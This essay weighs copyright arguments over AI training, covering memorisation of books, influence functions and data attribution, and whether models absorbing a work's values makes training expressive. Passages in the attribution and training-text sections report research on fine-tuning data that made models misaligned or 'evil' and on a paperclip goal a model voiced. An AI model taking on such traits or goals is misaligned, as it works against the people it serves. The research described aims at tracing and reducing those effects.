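The role of the assistant probably explains much of this. In fine-tuning, thousands of replies come from one speaker, the assistant, so anything they imply about that speaker applies to the model's later replies. In pretraining, a cruel blog post is evidence about one blogger. Recognising that the blogger is cruel helps the model predict the post, but gives it no reason to expect cruelty from the next writer. If a developer fine-tuned an assistant on thousands of replies that recommended closing bridges because of tiny cracks, this persona account predicts that the assistant would also become cautious about medicine and money. A memoir about someone that cautious, included in the pretraining data, would teach the model that such a person exists, and later training would determine whether the assistant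 resembled that person.

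## What can be traced to a single work

Copyright protects particular books, photographs and articles, so a court may want to know what a model learned from one of them. The experiments that changed models' values can't show this, because they added or removed thousands of documents at a time. A single work's wording is much easier to find in a model than the values the work expresses.

### Measuring memorisation

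*Memorisation* is a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word, or nearly so. To test for it, a researcher gives the model the text just before a passage and works out how likely the model is to continue with exactly that passage. The model produces one token at a time, so the answer is a product:

probability of the passage = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(last token)

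Each P is the probability of a token given everything before it. The product shrinks quickly. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 99 per cent will reproduce the passage about 61 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per token, the figure is about 0.5 per cent. Even 90 per cent is a very high probability in ordinary prose, where several different words could usually come next. A model that gives probabilities this high to 50 tokens in a row has almost certainly trained on the passage.

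Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this test to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025, revised July 2026). They moved a 100-token window along each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that a model prompted with the first 50 tokens would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token.

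The team checked that threshold, which may look low, against books that the models could not have seen. In a novel published in 2025, after the models' training, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached one chance in a quadrillion.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. But it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. The next table compares that novel with *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta, showing the share of each book within passages of at least the stated probability. All three models were trained on Books3.

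| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
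| Pythia, 12 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

These figures treat each 50-token passage separately, so a high score doesn't mean the whole book can be extracted in one go. But the team did get a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1. They gave the model the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", always took the most likely continuation they could find, and supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped.

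A book's fame explains only some of the variation. Llama 3.1 had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while similar-sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4 and 6 per cent. Longer prompts also reveal more memorised text. Llama 3.1 could reproduce about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that both sides in the lawsuits oversimplify. A model is not a copy of everything it trained on, but Llama 3.1 may well be a copy of *Harry Potter*, in the sense the Munich court adopted for song lyrics. They also think authors will struggle to sue as a group over memorisation, because the amount memorised varies from book to book. Sag concedes that even 0.001 per cent of trillions of tokens is a lot of text. For a training set of 15 trillion tokens, it would come to about 1,500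 books of 100,000 tokens each.

### What compression keeps

No model has room to memorise everything. Tice and colleagues' models trained on about 80 tokens for every weight. If each weight is a 16-bit number, that leaves a fifth of a bit per token, whereas storing ordinary prose exactly takes several bits per token even with a good predictor. The models therefore have to lose most of what is peculiar to any one text.

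Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, describe training as *lossy compression*. An MP3 file is small because it leaves out sounds that people can't hear. A language model, on their account, leaves out whatever doesn't help it predict text. They followed the 7-billion-weight Olmo 2 model through pretraining and estimated how much its activations revealed about the text it had read and about the text to come. (They call the latter quantity "expressivity", which has nothing to do with expression in copyright.) They then took the ratio:

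optimality = information about the text to come ÷ information about the text already read

A ratio of 1 would mean the model kept only what was useful for prediction. Early in training, the model gained information about upcoming text. Once its loss began to level off, it started discarding information about individual input tokens while keeping most of what helped with prediction, and the ratio moved towards 1. A version with one billion weights never achieved this second phase.

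If this is right, a model benefits from keeping a habit of phrasing that thousands of writers share, because it helps with thousands of documents, while a detail from one memoir, such as the eleven-mile detour around Harlow Mill, helps with almost nothing else. That fits the finding that most models memorise little of most books.

The word "lossy" does not settle the copyright question, since an MP3 is still a copy of a song. The estimates are also averages over web text and use at most four tokens of context, so they can't show which works survive compression.

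Models do retain some information related to values. Conklin and colleagues measured how clearly a model's activations distinguish replies that people preferred from replies they rejected. Across 47 models, this measure correlated at 0.76 with scores on standard tests of ability. In the two model families they examined, post-training could increase the measure while hardly changing how much the model retained overall. But the measure doesn't identify which texts a model learned the distinction from.

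### Leaving a text out

*Data attribution* methods estimate how much particular training texts contributed to a given output or behaviour. The most direct method is to train the model twice, once with the text and once without it, and compare the two models. To find out what the bridge memoir contributed, a researcher could ask both models whether to release software with an unexplained fault.

This is impractical for large models because a full answer would require training a new model for every text. Chance differences between training runs can also easily hide the effect of one document. Two models trained on identical text will differ slightly if they start from different random weights or read the text in a different order. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a careful version of the test on a small GPT-2 model. Measuring the effects of just 50 training examples took 2,550 training runs, because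 the researchers repeated everything with 50 random seeds.

*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training text and q is the output the researcher wants to explain. L is the loss, and ∇L(z) is its gradient on z, a list with one number per weight. ∇L(q) is the same list for the output, and the raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. H is the *Hessian*, a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. With this choice of sign, a positive score means training on z made q more likely. Dividing the score by the number of training texts estimates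 how much higher the loss on q would have been without z.

A toy model with two weights shows what the Hessian does. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) for the training text and (1, 1) for the output. Multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the text seems to have made the output more likely. But suppose the rest of the training data constrains the first weight more than the second, with curvatures of 4 and 1. The text could then move the first weight only a quarter as far as its gradient suggests, and the score becomes 2/4 − 1 = −0.5, which means the text made the output less likely.

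For a model with 6.9 billion weights, the full Hessian would have nearly 50 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. One approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its table with a combination of much smaller ones. *TiKMiX* (2025) credits Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic with using EK-FAC in 2023 to apply influence functions to language models with 50 billion weights. Their examples suggested that a text's influence depended largely on surface features such as shared wording, though in larger models the influential texts had a more abstract connection to the output.

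### How well the estimates match retraining

The formula assumes that training continued until no small change to the weights would reduce the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The usual mathematical corrections make the formula estimate something slightly different from the effect of leaving a text out, so researchers have to check its estimates against real retraining.

One common check, the *linear datamodeling score*, measures how well influence scores predict the performance of models trained on different parts of the data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 models for each comparison, each trained on half of the data. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. Because the test removes half of the data at a time, a method could do well on it and still be useless for measuring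 the influence of a single book.

Sindlinger and colleagues studied four grammatical patterns, such as the one in "the boy hurt himself". For each pattern, they removed every sentence they could find that used it from the training data of small models, then retrained the models. For three of the four patterns, the larger retrained models did no better than chance, so the original models must have learned those patterns mainly from the removed sentences. The team then checked whether influence functions, applied to the original models, would pick out the same sentences.

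The results varied a lot by pattern. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern, but for "the boy hurt himself" the figure was at most 30 per cent. Many of the rest were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". A simple keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly.

Influence functions did worse with facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. At most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and most mentioned only one. The method may not be the only reason for this. The team had removed every sentence they could find that named both halves, along with many that named one, and retrained the model on the rest of Wikipedia. By their figures, it still answered correctly on about 60 per cent of the facts that the original model had got right. Some of those answers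 may have been lucky guesses from related facts, but the original model could have guessed from those facts too.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how well attribution methods trace a model's answers to their source documents when many documents teach the same thing. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible for each answer. When each fact appeared in one document, the best method, TRAK, found that document about 90 per cent of the time, but it found fewer than 10 per cent of the documents when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded ones. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

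Part of this failure came from the methods. The evidence for a fact usually lay in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document obscured it. When Yu and colleagues changed the loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of the right documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. This is more encouraging for tracing facts than for tracing values such as the memoir narrator's respect for caution, which may not depend on any small group of tokens.

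### Tracing a trait

The standard formula explains one particular output, whereas a trait appears in many different outputs. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replaced the output's loss with the model's activation along a direction for the trait, such as a persona vector:

influence of z on a trait = ∇(activation along the vector)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

They tested this on four fine-tuning datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, including bad medical advice and insecure code. They ranked the examples by their influence on the "evil" trait, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. Its evil score fell substantially with every dataset. Training on only the highest-ranked examples generally raised the score. A shortcut that measured how far each example's activations pointed along the vector was about 20 times faster and often worked nearly as well.

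The retraining makes this good evidence that researchers can trace a trait to groups of fine-tuning examples. But the team had built each dataset so that half of its examples were bad, which made the bad examples much easier to find than they would be in pretraining. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) comes closer to the pretraining problem. It uses influence functions to find toxic training text and suppress its effect, in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. The standard method did not trace toxic behaviour accurately, so the researchers adapted it. Combined with other safety training, their version made models 10 to 30 times less toxic. But it looks for a whole category of text rather than one author's contribution.

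Studies of ordinary moral and political views rely on weaker evidence. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used a search tool to find training documents associated with a model's answers to moral questions. For answers in English, 96.4 per cent of those documents came from pretraining. A high share is unsurprising because pretraining supplies nearly all the text a model sees, and finding a related document does not show that it affected the answer. Ceron and colleagues compared models with entire datasets. Vetter and colleagues identified individual web pages that activated misaligned persona features, but they had to search a substitute collection because the models' pretraining data is secret. None of these studies traces a model's values to a single pretraining work.

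### One book in five million

A text's share of the training data is a simple check on Sag's claim that a single text's influence is typically "microscopic." A book of 100,000 tokens makes up one part in 5 million of a 500-billion-token training set, and would make up one part in 151 million of the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model.

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1 per cent of the 500 billion tokens of training text, the equivalent of about 50,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. Misaligned choices on the held-out questions fell by 34 points, which is about 0.0007 points per book if the drop is divided equally. At that rate, it would take roughly a hundred books to change the result on one of the 1,503 questions.

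An equal division is only a rough guide, because some text has much more effect than its length suggests. Used at the end of training, a tenth as much text, or about 5,000 books, gave most of the benefit. The 6,400 government-scripted articles that shifted a model's answers about China in Waight and colleagues' study would amount to 64 books if they averaged 1,000 tokens. But there was little other Chinese text to offset those articles, whereas there is a vast amount of English writing to offset the bridge memoir, which mentions its moral once.

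So Sag is probably right about a typical book. Tice and colleagues could not have detected the effect of leaving out any one of the 50,000 book-sized portions, but leaving out all of them would have removed the whole effect. The small influence of each work is therefore not evidence that authors contributed little as a group. Sag accepts this, contrasting the "enormous collective value" of training data with the "negligible marginal contribution" of any one work. Sag thinks this mismatch makes licensing the whole internet impossible, because finding and paying each owner would often cost more than the permission was worth.

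### Images that depend on no single artist

Judging by the arithmetic, each work probably has a tiny influence. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) found that, for image generators, the influence of any single work on a given picture can disappear almost completely.

Researchers avoided retraining by building each image generator from many components, which they trained separately on overlapping sets of images. To see what a generator would have produced without a certain image, they switched off every component that had trained on it. They had assigned the images so that at least one remaining component had trained on each of the other images. They kept the starting random noise the same, so any change in the picture came from the missing training data.

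Dai and Gifford removed one training image at a time and recorded the largest change this caused in each generated picture, which they called the *counterfactual radius*. For some generators, they instead removed all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. They built 24 generators from training sets of 256 to 162,770 images, and the radius shrank as the sets grew. With simple black-and-white images of digits, 14 of 3,731 generated pictures stayed the same in every pixel, whatever was removed.

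Two of their examples show why a generated picture's resemblance to an artwork is a poor guide to how much that artist's work influenced it. A generator trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting that may be by Robert Campin. Removing Campin's work changed the picture noticeably. A generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture close to Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, but removing everything by Jones left it largely the same. Other painters' works had evidently been enough to produce it.

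Dai and Gifford tested whether the radius shrinks only because a single image is a smaller share of a larger set. They divided a collection of digits into 96 groups and always removed one whole group, and the radius still shrank as the training set grew. They suggest that large datasets are redundant, meaning that whatever matters to the model appears in many places, so no single source is necessary. They also confirmed the basic result on a small scale by training 1,282 ordinary generators from scratch.

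Redundancy is a property of the data, so Dai and Gifford expect the same effect in other kinds of model. The Wikipedia experiment is some evidence for this, since many facts remained after the sentences that stated them were removed. A value should be at least as redundant as a fact. Thousands of writers admire people who put safety before convenience, and a model trained without the bridge memoir would learn as much from the others. But nobody has run the equivalent test on a large language model, and the largest of these image sets was tiny by commercial standards.

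Sag cites the study in the brief to Judge Stein. A copyright owner normally has to prove that the developer had access to the work, and Dai and Gifford suggest that an unattributable output might help the developer deny it. That seems doubtful where the developer's own records show that it downloaded the work and trained on it, because the experiment shows only that the picture would have looked the same without the work.

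### Works that everyone copies or quotes

The redundancy argument fails for memorised text. Dai and Gifford note that commercial image generators trained on around a billion images can produce near-copies of those images, at a rate of about one in a million. They also point out that removing duplicates from a training set should make a model less likely to reproduce a work, but may make the remaining influence easier to trace because fewer substitutes are left.

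Repeated wording can usually be traced to one author. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that many websites quote. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still complete some passages in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but these were quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. It is easy to tell who wrote such lines, even when it is hard to tell which web page a model learned them from. Repetition makes values harder to trace to one author, because most of the people who repeat an attitude are separate authors with an equal claim to it.

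A very famous book might be an exception. *1984* may have shaped how a model writes about surveillance, through its own text and the many essays and reviews about it. Deleting the novel from the training data would leave most of that commentary in place. Memorising the book doesn't show that a model has absorbed its outlook, since Llama 3.1 can reproduce the ruling party's slogans as well as the hero's doubts about them.

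The paperclip goal that Claude Opus 4 gave is a similar case. It almost certainly came from one well-known thought experiment, but so many people have retold the idea in their own words that removing any single version would probably have made no difference.

A developer can also deliberately give one text an unusually large influence. Minder and colleagues' constitution was a single document, but the model learned its values through a huge number of reflections and example conversations. A novel could have a comparable effect if a developer fine-tuned an assistant on thousands of replies in the narrator's voice.

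## Whether absorbed values make training expressive in the legal sense

Training text can change a model's values, even though one book seldom changes them measurably. A critic of the AI developers could turn this finding into a legal argument:

1. Models take on values from their training text.
2. Values are part of what a work expresses.
3. Training therefore uses works for what they express.
4. Training is therefore not a non-expressive use.

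In this form, the argument does not show that a result from machine learning refutes a premise developers rely on in court, but a revised version is a bigger problem for them.

### Two senses of "express"

The first step is sound enough. The argument requires only that models take some values from text in bulk, and they can do so even though post-training decides much of what a chatbot does with the values in its pretraining text. The second step is true in ordinary English, since the narrator of the bridge memoir clearly expresses respect for caution.

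The meaning of "express" shifts between the third and fourth steps. The third step follows only in the ordinary sense, in which a work expresses its author's attitudes, while the fourth depends on the copyright sense, in which expression is the wording, selection and arrangement of a work. Under Section 102(b), copyright doesn't protect ideas or principles, and a moral attitude restated in other words seems to be one or the other. So far, the argument has established only that training uses works to obtain something copyright doesn't protect.

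Suppose someone else publishes a memoir about a harbour pilot who kept every ship in port for a storm that never came. The two books share a cautious attitude but no sentences, scenes or characters. A model could learn much the same caution from either. That attitude can't be what makes the first book its author's property, because the pilot's child would then need a licence from the inspector's child to publish the second.

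In *Training on Trial*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, Bruni reports the legal scholar Edward Lee's argument that the market dilution theory effectively gives authors exclusive rights over styles and genres, and that it suppresses lawful speech by treating non-infringing works as harmful. Ownership of attitudes would be worse on both counts, because the first person to publish a popular argument against a war could charge everyone who later agreed with it.

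In the experiments on number sequences, a model picked up a preference for owls from digits that had no visible connection with owls. A new attitude in a model therefore doesn't prove that the model was trained on anyone's expression of that attitude.

In this form, the argument doesn't affect the communication version of the non-expressive premise, which depends on who reads the copied works. It does show that some statements of the content version are incomplete. Brauneis reports that OpenAI and Bloomberg, in early motions to dismiss lawsuits against them, said their models learn only facts or information and the basics of language, such as grammar. That description leaves out values such as respect for caution. But a developer can fix this by adding ideas and attitudes, which copyright doesn't protect either.

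### Values that arrive through wording

A better argument is based on how values reach the model, not on the claim that copyright protects them. The model can learn the narrator's respect for caution only from the words on the page, and most of that respect is conveyed by the choice and order of details, such as putting the father's saying just before the verdict. Copyright does protect selection and arrangement, so on this argument training uses protected expression to learn a value that copyright doesn't cover.

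Some of the Supreme Court's language supports the argument. In *Bleistein v. Donaldson* (1903), a case about circus posters, Justice Holmes described a work as the "personal reaction of an individual upon nature" and wrote that personality "always contains something unique". What a person admires or despises is surely part of that reaction. Brauneis, who quotes the passage, adds that an author's choices need not be deliberate. An attitude that an author expresses in a description without noticing could still have shaped the protected wording.

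Brauneis illustrates these small choices with *Fox 8*, a story by George Saunders, a named plaintiff in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Its narrator, a fox with poor spelling, announces "We are very open and honest with Chikens!" before describing a deal in which the foxes take the eggs. The joke about self-serving ideas of fairness depends on the fox's cheerfulness and bad spelling, so a summary could keep the moral but would lose most of what makes a reader feel it.

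The experiment with Chinese news is some evidence that this matters for models. Articles with similar subjects and dates affected a model's answers differently depending on whether the government had scripted them.

The revised argument largely succeeds against the content version, but that version was already weak because models learn to write well from good writing. Values matter more for a model that writes nothing for the public. For example, a model that trains on novels and only flags cruel messages doesn't tell its users stories, but it may still rely on what it learned about cruelty from the novels.

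A defender could cite *Sega*, since a developer who copies wording to reach an attitude seems to be in Accolade's position. However, Accolade wanted only the unprotected parts of the code, while most developers also want the model to write well. Brauneis also denies that someone may copy a book without permission merely because the skill it teaches is free. By the same reasoning, a person who photocopied an essay on forgiveness could not defend the copy by saying that nobody owns forgiveness. That person could have bought or borrowed the essay, whereas Accolade had to copy Sega's code to read it. A developer falls between the two, since it can buy the book but must still copy the text to train on it.

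The communication version still holds, because it already assumes that the copies contain expression and depends only on who receives that expression. A user who gets cautious advice about releasing software receives an attitude that thousands of writers share, but none of the memoir's sentences.

Even a complete refutation of the non-expressive premise would not decide a lawsuit, as the developers' wins on training in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* show.

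### Thousands of essays

Suppose a developer trains a model on several thousand essays about what people owe to future generations. The model then starts to mention long-term effects when users ask about pensions or dams, without copying any sentence from the essays.

The legal scholar Oren Bracha, whom Brauneis discusses, would call what the model learned social information, meaning patterns common to many works rather than the content or form of any one of them. Lemley and Casey make a similar point with the example of a company that copies photographs of stop signs to train a computer to recognise them, and has no interest in how each photographer framed the picture. They admit in a footnote that varied angles and lighting improve the training. Variety probably helps with the essays too, because a model trained on the same concern in many wordings is less likely to tie it to any one of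 them.

Human authors still pay for most of the books they learn from, which is a good objection to a special exemption for machines, but it does not give the essayists a claim to the outlook. Both versions of the premise work fairly well here. Under the content version, the outlook can be treated as an idea, although the writing skill learned with it still needs explaining. The communication version holds unless the model has memorised some of the essays.

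If the essays came from an anthology compiled by one editor, much of the outlook might come from the editor's selection. Experiments with preference data have shown that choosing which examples to keep can be enough to pass on a trait. Copyright can protect an original selection, so the editor might have a claim over the copying of the collection, but still not over the concern for future generations.

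### A living author's manner

A developer might fine-tune a model on every book by one living novelist to imitate her style. Courts have generally refused to protect style by itself. Bruni cites *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit denied protection to an artist's general style in glass sculpture. In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the ruling in *Bartz* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Alsup assumed only for the sake of argument that copyright could cover "one author's identifiable expressive style". He noted that Anthropic's models had not reproduced such a style for the public.

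In a 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, which Bruni describes, AI models and writers with postgraduate training in creative writing imitated the styles of well-known authors. When the models had only a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions, while other readers had mixed preferences. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its passages for style and overall quality.

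Bruni takes this as a sign that individual works can matter even in a very large training set. The experiment doesn't show that, because fine-tuning gave each author's books far more influence than they would have in pretraining. But the experiment does make the content version very hard to defend for the novelist's books, since her particular choices are what the developer wants. Lemley and Casey, who are otherwise sympathetic to machine learning, wrote that the fair use question should be "much tougher" when a system is trained to make a song in the style of Ariana Grande.

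A novelist's manner includes what she finds funny or contemptible, so the model may also pick up some of her outlook. Copyright protects neither her manner nor her outlook by itself. But under *Nichols*, copying a combination of small choices can infringe even if anyone may copy each one alone. If the model's stories combined her kind of narrator, her usual plot and her running jokes, they might infringe even without a matching sentence. The communication version protects the developer only if the stories don't copy such a combination, and perhaps not even then, given Sag's concession about fine-tuning on a small number of works.

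OpenAI designed its image generator DALL-E 3 to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Brauneis replies that such a filter is an admission that the model has learned the styles, and that copyright lasts for 70 years after an artist's death. The U.S. Copyright Office, however, says effective filters can make the training more transformative because they leave the system less able to serve the purpose of the original works.

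### A borrowed character

The developer's position is weakest when an assistant is based on a protected fictional character. For example, an assistant might be based on the detective in a recent series of novels, who never lies to a suspect and distrusts anyone in a hurry. Anyone may write about a detective who refuses to lie, but under *Nichols*, copyright can protect a character who is sufficiently developed and distinct. The detective's honesty, which anyone may use on its own, then becomes part of what identifies a protected character, along with her name, history and habits.

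*Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (Sag, 2023) named this difficulty the *Snoopy problem*. *Copyright and AI Training*, on Matthew Sag's website, defines it as the tendency of generative models to memorise and reproduce distinctive protected characters. The more abstractly copyright protects a character, the more likely a model is to reproduce it. This seems to be because abstract protection covers the character in every pose and setting, so almost any recognisable output can infringe.

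The same problem can arise in text. A model could portray the detective convincingly without repeating 50 tokens from any of the novels, so the usual test for memorisation would not detect it. Removing duplicate passages from the training data would not help much either, because her character is consistent across scenes that share no wording.

Neither version of the premise helps the company here, because the assistant depends on the author's creative choices and its users interact with the character herself. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which the absorbed values could help prove infringement.

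Sag (2026) argues in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* that companies can preserve their fair use defence by monitoring and filtering what their models produce. Sag expects these measures to lay the foundation for a licensing industry like the one around YouTube's Content ID, which detects copyrighted material in uploaded videos. A filter could catch a fictional detective's name or a drawing of Snoopy. It would be less likely to catch an assistant that had a new name but kept the detective's scruples and manners, and a court would have to decide how many shared traits amount to infringement.

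Most assistants are not modelled this closely on anyone. If the persona selection model is right, they draw on fictional characters, but a blend of many helpful robots is probably closer to a stock type than to any one author's creation.

### The comparison with human readers

People absorb values from books too, and copyright law has never required them to pay for it. Alsup wrote that it would be "unthinkable" to make readers pay each time they remembered a book or drew on it in their own writing. Lemley and Casey argue that people often copy expression when they only want the ideas in it, that such copying is frequently fair use, and that machines should be treated the same way.

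The comparison between a model and a human reader is strong for values. A person who becomes more forgiving after reading a novel owes the novelist nothing for the change. If a reader does nothing wrong by absorbing an attitude, absorbing one can hardly be wrong when a model does it. Any complaint has to concern something else, such as the copying or the scale.

The U.S. Copyright Office argues that a student cannot copy every book in a library to get an education, and it sees no reason to allow more copying because a computer does it. It adds that people keep only imperfect impressions, filtered through their own memories and worldviews, whereas training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can create at "superhuman speed and scale". The training files do contain perfect copies, but most of what the weights retain is not a perfect copy.

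A reader comes to a book with convictions and can argue with the values it expresses, while a model has no convictions at the start of pretraining. But the rest of the model's training data includes many texts that disagree with the book, and these may have a similar effect to a reader's convictions.

Alsup and the Office differ mainly over whether learning justifies further copies of a book once someone has paid for the first. Alsup, too, accepted that people may have to pay for that first copy, and he refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies.

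Brauneis gives two reasons why the law treats reading so leniently, and neither applies well to computers. The first is that people have poor memories. If everyone could recall a page perfectly after one look, showing someone a book would be much like giving them a copy, and copyright would probably have developed differently. The second is that readers act on their reactions, which builds an author's reputation and income. If the bridge memoir persuaded a reader to value caution, that reader might recommend it to friends or buy the author's next book. A model would pass on the caution without sending anyone to the memoir, which gives the author a reason to feel cheated even though anyone is free to adopt the attitude.

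Bruni adds that courts have rejected similar comparisons. In *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), the Second Circuit refused to treat the resale of digital music files like the resale of used records, because transferring a file creates a new copy. The case is only partly relevant, since ReDigi's customers received the music itself.

Some lawyers would avoid the word "learning". Flynn and Tagavi, in *Missed Anthropic Perspectives & Mixed AI Meta-Phors Cloud Copyright Law*, warn that the word may lead judges to think a model internalises a work's themes, when its weights only encode correlations. They concede that chess champions and musicians who play by ear also learn by recognising patterns. The experiments on values further weaken the contrast between internalising themes and encoding correlations, because models applied attitudes from training documents to situations the documents did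 not describe. Whether this counts as comprehension probably matters less to copyright than what the developer copied and what users received.

Comparing training to human reading can also hurt developers. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that training Claude was like teaching a person to read and write, and that they were entitled to forbid it. According to Bruni, law professors supporting the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta's purpose was the same as the book's. Chhabria answered that this is not how a human reads. A developer who insists that training is like reading cannot consistently give that answer. The comparison also undermines the communication version, which excuses the copying because no human reads the copies. Brauneis observes that the two defences make opposite assumptions about whether machines are like human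 readers.

### Statistics in court, values in the laboratory

The evidence does not quite support the common suspicion that developers describe books as mere statistics in court but choose them for their values in the laboratory. In *Bartz*, the evidence about how Anthropic chose its books concerned the quality of the writing, not its morals. Researchers studying values mostly used text produced for their experiments, such as synthetic stories about AI or comments based on a constitution.

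The inconsistency is clearer for expression than for values, because Anthropic's statement to the Copyright Office is hard to reconcile with choosing books for their prose.

Developers have a good reply that they can learn statistical patterns from a text and still accept that the model absorbs its values, because absorbing values is one effect of training. Choosing a text for its values also means choosing it for its ideas, which anyone may use. Under the content version, a company that picked essays on forgiveness for their outlook would have a better argument than one that picked them for their sentences.

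However, the reply does not address purpose under the first fair use factor. OpenAI has argued that authors created the works in training sets mainly for their "standalone entertainment value", while OpenAI uses them to teach computers patterns. Brauneis answers that people learn from almost every work they enjoy, so using works to teach is not a wholly new purpose. This answer is especially convincing for moral essays, which people write to change what readers approve of. A developer who trains an assistant on them to change what it approves of has a rather similar aim, although the immediate audience is a machine.

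How much this similarity matters depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, an essay on forgiveness is one text among millions, and the finished model may be used mostly for emails and code. But if a developer fine-tuned an assistant on one philosopher's essays so that it would give the same kind of moral advice, the assistant's purpose would be close to that of the essays. Evidence that the assistant had absorbed the essays' values could then count against the developer under the first fair use factor, without anyone having to show that copyright protects values.

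### Extracting value from books

Bruni makes a separate argument about *value extraction*, where "value" means creative and economic worth, not moral attitudes. Normally, some of the money from successful works pays for new ones. A publisher with a bestselling memoir, for example, can afford to risk publishing an unknown writer. Bruni argues that training takes structure, style and richness from existing works, but the developer earns the money and may not pay anything back. Much of the model's output has no human author, so copyright does not protect it, and it does not give anyone the usual incentive to create more.

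Unlike market dilution, this does not require anyone to buy a machine-written book instead of a human one. Bruni argues that the system could produce too few new protected works even if every author's sales held steady.

Bruni acknowledges several limits. The law on machine-written text could change, and people who select or rework a model's output may already qualify for copyright in the result. Publishers and platforms often keep much of the money from copyright, so stronger protection might not help most authors. The market is too new to measure the harm with confidence. Authors have always borrowed from each other without paying, and it is unclear whether training is the same thing on a larger scale or something new.

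The last of these is the most serious problem. Much of the value in a book is free to take, so showing that a developer gained something valuable does not show that the developer owed the author anything for it. Anyone may also reuse text that has no copyright, so the public does not simply lose it. The argument is more persuasive as a reason to worry about the future supply of books than as a way to decide what a model took from any one of them.

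It also applies better to prose than to moral attitudes. An essayist who wants people to be more forgiving isn't harmed by a model's forgiving advice in itself, and might be pleased by it. But the essayist loses readers and income if users no longer have a reason to look for the essay.

Licensing could return some of the money. Stability AI trained its music generator, Stable Audio, entirely on music licensed from the platform Audiosparx. Brauneis reports that about 10 per cent of the platform's musicians opted out when it first publicised the arrangement. The rest receive some payment, though the amounts are not public. Under this kind of licence, the developer pays to use whole recordings, so nobody has to work out which styles or attitudes the model learned from them.
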